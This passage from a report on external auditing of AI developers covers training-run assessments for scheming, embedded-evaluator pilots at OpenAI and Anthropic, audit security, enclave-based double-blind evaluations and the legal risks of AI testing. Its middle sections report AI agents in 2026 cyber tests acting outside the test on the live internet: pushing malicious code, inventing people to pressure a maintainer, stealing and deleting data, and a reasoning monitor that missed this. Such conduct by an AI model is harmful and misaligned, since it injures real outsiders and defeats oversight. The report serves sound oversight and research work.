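OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR discloses that the private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning and that OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement is reassuring about the seven answers, but the missing context concerns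 the subject they had agreed not to investigate.

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", and in some ways it was. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still running, showed them transcripts that it said were unredacted, and kept supplying data after they criticised what they had already received.

But they also admitted that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. That worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any voluntary investigation has this weakness, because the company can refuse the next one, which gives investigators a reason to be gentle even if nobody asks them to be.

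### Training-run assessments

Three weeks before the investigators arrived at OpenAI, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed training-run assessments to study how behaviour arises. Outsiders would examine the later stages of a model's training, including how the developer responded to warning signs.

Apollo Research is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities from them. It argues that a scheming model can pass tests of the final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be clumsier, or write down a plan that a later one keeps out of its reasoning trace.

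Apollo Research acknowledges that it is uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge naturally. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that comparing checkpoints can reveal a trend, as it did in the o3 experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

The proposal has three parts, and outsiders would gain access to them gradually.

**Checkpoint evaluations** come first because they don't require access to training data. The auditor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run on successive checkpoints, or query the checkpoints directly. Apollo Research prefers direct queries, which let the auditor follow up on odd results. But it thinks developers could start running auditors' tests immediately.

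**Data inspections** cover the examples the model learned from, the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, and the transcripts of the model's attempts at those tasks. Suppose a checkpoint of Heron pretends to share its developers' goals during an artificial test. The transcripts could show whether it also did this in training, where a high score would have reinforced the pretence. They might also show whether the cause was one bad dataset, which is fairly easy to replace, or the combined effect of hundreds of tasks, which is harder to fix. Apollo Research expects developers under pressure to favour the explanation with the easier fix, and wants an outsider to check it.

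In a **process review**, the auditor reads a record of what the developer's staff noticed during training and how they responded. For example, engineers might train Heron on some examples of nicer reasoning each time they find alarming passages in its reasoning. Each response may be sensible, but after enough rounds they will in effect have trained Heron to write reasoning that doesn't alarm them. A clean reasoning trace would then be much weaker evidence of safety, and an auditor would need the history to know this. Apollo Research admits that nobody yet knows how many such corrections are too many.

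A developer could leave an embarrassing decision out of its record. Using the three methods together would make this harder, because an auditor who saw a sudden change between two checkpoints with no matching entry could ask about it.

Developers will worry more about their secrets than about delay, since this work can be done during training and need not hold up a release. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that can be stated in a sentence, such as an improvement to an algorithm. The auditor can study bulk data on the developer's own machines, with limits on how much data leaves those machines. Such limits don't protect a one-sentence secret, because the auditor will remember it, so the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

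To limit the risk, a pilot could use an old training run, or only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The auditor could also write instructions for an AI grader and let the developer run the grader over the data and return the scores. But Apollo Research thinks auditors would need to see at least some raw data to get the instructions right.

Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but it acknowledges that companies may not volunteer. Developers already look for faults that make their models less useful, and they know their own systems better than outsiders do. Outsiders are therefore most useful for finding problems that developers have less reason to look for.

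### Promises of employee-like access

An auditor can do some of this from outside, but following a training run as it happens is much easier for an evaluator embedded in the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to admit embedded evaluators in a September essay about pacing AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered them "employee-like access" on 12 September.

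Outside researchers answered within days. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
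2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, which may report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
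4. The company does not punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Customers' data is an exception.

Some signatories work for organisations that would do the evaluating, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have a stake in the outcome. But the conditions would also restrict them. The access condition is essentially the parity principle, under which evaluators' access would be measured against that of the company's own risk staff.

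On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk directly to employees.

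Accenture appears to fail the letter's first condition. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the product it will evaluate. Anthropic is also paying for the work, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

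Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a looser standard of independence, under which evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could meet this standard and still have good reason not to upset a partner. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may be valuable, but its conclusions will be more credible if an evaluator without such ties reaches them too.

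Anthropic has also brought in evaluators with fewer commercial ties. It is working with METR and SecureBio and has held early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research drew concern in the field, but Anthropic redacted parts of it, so readers saw much less than METR had.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI first published its expectations for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas and seven principles, and that one of the principles gives it time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four pilots. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the pilots' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors have also published their own accounts,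 Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, and staff |
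| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including anything its own tests missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own analysis software |

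These pilots involve much more than a week of testing a finished model. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. An outsider with only the finished model could check the claim about tests and perhaps part of the claim about reasoning. Checking the claims about training and internal use requires the company's records.

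The pilots also differ, despite their shared label. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make the models safer, but it is a weak substitute for an audit.

Critics accept that the pilots are useful but say they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

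The restriction on conversations is probably more damaging. Von Arx points out that employees can tell outsiders what those outsiders have missed, and an employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to make it if management has to know first. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an accurate account if no document supports it. Apollo Research may at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

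How much auditors need Slack access depends on the claim they are testing. Transluce can judge the quality of a test without reading staff messages. But an auditor checking whether a warning got a response would miss a great deal without them, because people often raise problems informally before anyone writes a report.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A pilot is a reasonable start, but Altman had promised employee-like access without waiting for a standard, and the company's ordinary risk staff presumably don't need clearance to talk to a colleague.

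Transluce's agreement will let it study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but not publish results about such models. If it found such a model behaving like the Hugging Face attackers in July, it could not report this publicly. The full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them but has no evident duty to publish them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Transluce plans to report every request it makes for further access and whether OpenAI agreed, which would let outsiders judge the access for themselves. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the terms.

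## The dangers of privileged access and how to contain them

Developers often cite security as their reason for limiting what auditors can see. Audits carry three separate dangers. Someone may use the auditor's access to steal the model or the company's trade secrets. The developer may learn the auditor's secret test questions, which would make later scores untrustworthy. The model may harm outsiders during a test, as happened more than once in 2026. A measure that protects against one of these dangers may do nothing about the others, or even make them worse.

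### Theft, leaks and the Access–Risk Matrix

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the model's complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak in their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Most of their other real examples involve customers, employees or suppliers, and they acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. There is little public evidence about how often auditors leak anything.

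Their Access–Risk Matrix is a table a developer can consult before granting a request. Each row is a kind of access, such as querying the model or reading its training data, and each column is a risk. A cell is rated high if the access is a main means of attack, so that the attack would be much harder without it. It is rated medium if the access helps noticeably and low if the access contributes only indirectly.

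Suppose an auditor asks to query Heron and the developer is worried about theft. The matrix rates this combination medium. A thief could use a chat window to collect huge numbers of answers and train another model to imitate them (distillation), but could not download the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. The suggested controls include limiting and logging the auditor's queries, and a contract that bans collecting answers for distillation. A low limit would hinder a thorough audit, which also requires many queries.

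If the auditor asks to change Heron's weights, the developer may worry about tampering, a risk the matrix rates as high. Somebody with this access could plant a backdoor or remove the safety training. If the altered model were released, the change would affect every later user, whereas a jailbreak affects only one conversation. But an auditor who fine-tunes Heron normally works on a copy, which the developer can keep isolated and then delete. The main remaining danger is that someone steals or misuses the copy. The matrix doesn't distinguish between altering a model that reaches users and altering an isolated copy, though it presents its ratings as indicative and expected to change with context.

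The matrix shows that ordinary precautions matter for every kind of access. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make most of the other risks worse, so Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, passwords that expire automatically, and a checklist for closing accounts when an audit ends.

RUSI's May 2026 report considers only risks that people cause, deliberately or by accident. It leaves out misbehaviour by the model, an omission that began to look serious two months later.

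### The July tests at the UK AI Security Institute

In July, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to hack its way to a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full ability, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It had also left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Both choices were normal in its cyber tests.

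AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took on the live internet, outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which its own model was responsible.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
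| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that some attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them.

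The table is a poor guide to how often these models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The runs also affected one another, because an agent left instructions and accounts in public that later agents found and used. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol used a login credential that another company's agent had left behind.

AISI named several causes. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the task. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack but did not say how they could use the open internet. That omission probably mattered, given how much a more explicit ban helped in AISI's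 later test of Astra. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and was too slow to reconsider.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI says it learned of its model's part on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

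AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each cyber test. It promised finer control over which connections an agent can make, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task has a legitimate solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by August AISI had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases.

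In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published by AISI in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation to investigate the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

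These results make it hard to excuse the July behaviour as an honest mistake about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. But the replays were simulations, so they can't establish what the model believed in July. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

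### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

AISI had deliberately left internet access on. The security company Irregular thought its tests were isolated and told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them.

In one test, the name of the fictional target happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then operated the site using login details it had found. OpenAI reports that the model exploited a basic weakness and did not need to escape from anything. When OpenAI described the incident on 4 August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its review. Irregular told OpenAI that the same testing environment had caused related incidents at other companies.

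Anthropic has described four incidents of the same type, all in tests that a single outside partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Some did real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

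Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that harm was more likely but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. An auditor who runs a dangerous test should therefore rely on a monitor that watches the model's actions, not only one that reads its reasoning.

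Finding the incidents was also difficult. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation by METR. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

Irregular paused the tests, notified the affected parties and added safeguards to its testing environment. It is also writing a guide to containing such tests. Anthropic now sets requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of a test, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, what makes a test stop, and how quickly it learns of an incident.

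### How an enclave keeps two secrets

An auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. Even if nobody means to cheat, the questions can end up in the company's logs and later in its training data. The developer can promise not to keep records, but the auditor can't check. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research as strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue that secrecy matters most for highly sensitive tests, such as cybersecurity tests or tests run by government bodies.

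The auditor could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. A third option is a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data so that neither party sees the other's secrets. When the enclave starts, its chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory. The key stays inside the hardware and disappears when the enclave shuts down. Someone who opened the computer and copied its memory would get only encrypted data.

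Before sending anything, each side needs to know what the enclave will do with it. They find out through attestation, which works as follows:

1. As each layer of software loads, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the report is fresh, not a copy of an old one.
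4. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to. If any of them differ, it sends nothing.

Attestation identifies the program running in an enclave but doesn't show that the program is harmless. The program could still send the auditor's questions to the developer, so each side has to inspect the other's code. But that inspection may expose trade secrets, both in the code that runs the model and in the code that scores its answers.

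Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. No operation on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the auditor can accept hidden code without knowing what it calculates. Software from OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools, checks the hidden parts against the list. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to the recipients they agreed on. One side rents the enclave and can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.

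### The Gemini pilot

The first double-blind evaluation of a commercial model took place in 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, but that trial used public questions and GPT-2, an old public model, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

In the new pilot, Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and AVERI audited it. AVERI is a nonprofit research institute led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used questions about dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions. Google could not see the questions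 or the answers, and the auditors could not see the weights.

Little extra computing is needed. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but this figure comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) measured less than 1% added delay for a model with about 32 billion weights and long inputs. Most of the pilot's cost was staff time for legal agreements and code review. That cost should fall if companies can reuse the agreements and software, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

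The pilot's guarantees were weaker than the design allows. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not fully inspect the code or fully check it against the approved list. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its fingerprints, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

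An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model AVERI was testing. The arrangement protects well against an accidental leak into training data, which is probably the most common problem, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Renting the enclave from another cloud company would help, although Google would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its encrypted weights.

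The auditor also can't tell from attestation whether customers use the same weights, because the developer uploads them after the software has started. The developer could submit a safer model than the one it sells. To rule that out, the auditor would need a way to match the tested weights to those in the public product.

Flash-Lite is small enough to fit on one chip, whereas the largest models need many chips with encrypted links between them. MINT Research reports that AVERI alone graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. The pilot showed that the method works, but neither side published a score, so the public learned nothing about Gemini's safety. Comparing Gemini's scores on secret and published questions would have been particularly useful, because a large gap could have shown that the model had already seen the published ones.

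### Where the auditor works

Most auditors use something simpler than an enclave. They either connect to an interface that the developer hosts or work at the developer's offices.

| Arrangement | The developer's secrets | The auditor's questions | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted interface | The weights stay with the developer, but someone with a stolen password could misuse or distil the model | The developer's servers receive them | Depends on what the auditor's test environment lets the model reach |
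| On-site work | Files can stay in the building, but auditors remember what they learn | The developer's computers usually process them | Depends on the developer's own test environment |
| Secure enclave | The auditor never sees the weights | Hidden, provided that the approved code can't leak them | The developer can't watch the model, so the auditor must |

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work because the developer can directly control access to weights and training data. Remote access adds risks, from a password accidentally posted online to spying by a hostile state. But Tlaie and Farrell thought on-site evaluation was not yet feasible, partly because governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. That obstacle applies mainly to compulsory inspections, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since invited outsiders to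 work on site.

On-site work is best for reading documents, interviewing staff and following up on surprises, but it protects test questions poorly. A hosted interface is cheaper and suits long series of experiments, including work on activations if the developer builds the tools for it. Tlaie and Farrell doubted in 2025 whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Hazy Research's experiment has since shown that they can, but enclaves are still awkward for exploratory work because both sides must approve the code before it runs.

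The last column of the table shows a conflict between two of the dangers. An enclave that hides the questions and answers from the developer also prevents the developer from noticing that the model has begun to attack someone. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a model that tampered with its own test software, because the fingerprints would no longer match. But their process takes fingerprints as software loads, so it is unclear how it would catch a later change. The fingerprint check also wouldn't stop a model from misusing a connection that the test allowed. Hacking tests in an enclave would need strict limits on outgoing connections and a monitor that the auditor runs.

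### Less access or better conditions

The risk of theft justifies refusing to give auditors copies of a closed model's weights, especially without strict controls on copying. It is a weaker reason to refuse them access to activations or fine-tuning on the developer's own machines. The risk that test questions will leak falls on the auditor, so it doesn't justify restricting the auditor's access. Auditors and developers should protect the questions with an enclave or, where a leak would matter less, a contract.

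Harm by the model is the hardest to contain. Keeping the classifiers on would help, and Anthropic found that the ones it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. But a test run with them on can't measure what someone could do after getting past them.

Cutting off the internet loses less information, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Some information is still lost, because an agent that can't download tools may seem less capable than it is. AISI's plan to permit only selected connections is a reasonable compromise if someone monitors those connections too, since OpenAI's agents misused even an internal server.

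Excluding outsiders would not remove the danger, since the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own test. Anthropic also says that outside partners provide more varied tests than it could build alone. But each additional organisation that runs such tests could set one up wrongly, and Irregular's error affected several companies. A developer can reasonably refuse to provide a model without cyber safeguards until the auditor shows that the test is isolated, monitored and easy to stop. The developer's own staff should have to meet the same conditions.

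Small auditors will find these conditions the hardest to meet, and a mistake could make them liable for harm to outsiders. Developers could let them use an existing contained environment, or several auditors could share the cost of one. Better containment would also help auditors keep the access they have. Reuters reported that after the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks but paused its own only briefly.

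## Which laws can catch people who test AI systems

A researcher who tests an AI system may face legal trouble even if the test harms nobody, because many of the relevant laws depend on whether the researcher had permission. Nobody appears to have prosecuted or sued a good-faith researcher for testing how an AI model behaves, so anyone judging the risk has to rely on the statutes and on cases about other technology.

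| Source of risk | Forbidden act | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Using a product in a way the customer agreed not to | A closed account, damages or a court order, but no criminal penalty |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Intentionally getting information from a computer without authorisation | 1 year in prison, 5 if done for profit, 10 for deliberate damage |
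| Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work | Civil damages of $200–$2,500 per act; 5 years and $500,000 if wilful and for financial gain |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Knowingly gaining unauthorised access to programs or data | 2 years, or 10 for impairing a computer |
| Laws on child sexual abuse imagery | Making, possessing or sharing it, including much AI-generated material | UK: 10 years for making it. US: 10 years for most possession, 20 for distribution |

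### Terms of service

An AI company's terms of use are a contract, so breaking them by trying to defeat a product's safeguards is not in itself a crime. The company could sue, but it would normally have to prove a loss to win substantial damages, and a researcher who tricks the product into writing one forbidden paragraph has caused it almost no loss.

An AI company can close a researcher's account without going to court. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Losing the account is the most likely penalty for most uninvited researchers, and it can end a project as effectively as a lawsuit.

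Lawsuits over research do happen elsewhere in the technology industry. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts from the site to study hate speech. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the CFAA. A federal judge dismissed the case about eight months later, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism.

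### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA, the main US anti-hacking law, covers practically every computer connected to the internet. It applies to people who use a computer without permission or exceed the permission they have. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected prosecutors' long-standing argument that people exceed their permission whenever they break a computer owner's written rules. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a number plate in exchange for money, which his department's rules forbade. The court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use that database, whatever his reason for looking. People exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them,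 such as a closed folder.

The court's decision helps people who test chatbots. A customer is entitled to send Heron questions, and a jailbreak changes what Heron writes without necessarily giving the customer access to anything off limits. That reasoning does not cover a jailbreak that makes Heron fetch files from the developer's internal systems. The court also left open whether a barrier has to be technical or can be a rule in a contract, so breaking the terms of service still carries some legal risk.

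The risk grows once a company tells someone to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a business had broken the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook's site after Facebook sent it a letter withdrawing permission. The court added that breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. A researcher who opens a new account after a developer explicitly bans them is therefore in a weaker legal position than one who only breaks the terms.

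In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It defined this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to make that kind of product safer. The department also told prosecutors not to bring cases that rest only on a breach of ordinary terms of service.

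The policy is useful, but it binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still prosecute testers under its own computer-crime law, a company can sue, and a later administration can withdraw the policy. It also refers only to security flaws, which leaves out much of what AI researchers look for.

AI companies have brought up jailbreaks in court, though not in cases against safety researchers. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, meaning that the person had used prompts that broke its terms to make ChatGPT reproduce articles. OpenAI made this point in its defence, not as a claim under the CFAA. Later that year Microsoft sued a group under the CFAA and section 1201 for getting around the safeguards on its AI service, but it accused them of using stolen customer credentials and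 selling the access.

### Section 1201 and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 protects the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Someone who breaks such a lock can be liable even if they never copy the work unlawfully. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can grant temporary exemptions for uses that the law would otherwise prevent. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research.

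In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a further exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The exemption would have covered tests for faults such as discrimination, which may have nothing to do with security. The Justice Department and some members of Congress wrote in support of protecting AI research.

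The Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable but refused the exemption, partly because it thought researchers did not need one. An exemption can help only if section 1201 is what stands in the way. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy report that the Office placed three common techniques outside the statute:

- using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) to get past a model's safeguards
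- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time

The U.S. Copyright Office explains the reasoning in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the official recommendation behind the decision. Geiger and Chopra call the clarification good news, and their allies in the Hacking Policy Council had asked for it. If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 over a jailbreak, the researcher can point to the Office's view.

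But the Office's view does not bind a court the way an exemption would, and it concerns only one statute. Opening a second account after a ban may be lawful under section 1201 and still raise the problem in *Power Ventures*.

Researchers who break encryption still face legal risk. Suppose Heron's developer sells a phone app that contains a small, encrypted copy of the model. A researcher who decrypts the app to look for a security flaw may be able to use the existing exemption, but one who decrypts it to find out whether the model treats black and white users differently probably can't. The developer might have to show that the encryption protects something copyrighted. It is unsettled whether model weights qualify, but the app's ordinary code almost certainly does. The exemptions also don't allow people to distribute tools for breaking encryption, so even a researcher who is protected may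 be unable to share their software with colleagues.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the deadline for proposing new exemptions in the next round was 24 August 2026. On 28 October the Office announced that it had grouped the proposals into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by 7 December and opponents by 22 February 2027. Supporters and neutral parties can reply by 22 March. AI researchers can get an exemption in this round only if one of the ten classes covers their work; otherwise they will probably have to wait until 2030.

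The Office also plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will reconsider. Security researchers should therefore keep their current protection until October 2030.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence for a person to use a computer to access programs or data when they know they have no authority to do so. Good intentions are not a defence. In a 2023 survey cited in campaigners' evidence to Parliament, 71% of threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods, worried about breaking the Act by accident.

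The Act may also be stricter than the CFAA about written rules. In *Allison* (1999), an American Express employee could open any customer's account on her computer but had permission to open only those assigned to her. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that opening the others could be unauthorised access. *Van Buren* would make a similar prosecution harder in the United States. Someone in Britain who sends Heron a rude or misleading prompt still has permission to use it, but a researcher who extracts data that the terms place off limits can rely less on the fact that no technical barrier stopped them.

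The government has promised to change the law. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, pledged in December 2025 to introduce a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* then described the proposal, based on sources whom officials had briefed:

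- It would protect only the scanning of systems connected to the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, before confirming that it was real.
- They would have to be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold.
- They would have to do the work themselves and could not direct anyone else to do it.

The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. In that form, the defence would give people who test AI models almost no protection, because jailbreaking is not scanning and few academics who study language models are likely to hold the accreditation. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would shield criminals, but people in the industry say that countries with looser rules have not reported trouble prosecuting them. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as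 several peers call for CMA reform* reports that members of the House of Lords were still calling for reform in the summer, during a debate on a separate cybersecurity bill.

In the meantime, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One told The Record about confessing to a senior police officer that they had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well be right, but an insurer or a university lawyer is unlikely to accept that assurance as protection.

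### Material that is a crime to create

Permission from the developer solves most of the problems above, but it does not help when the output itself is illegal. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material. A tester who wants to find out directly whether an image model will produce such material has to try to make it produce some.

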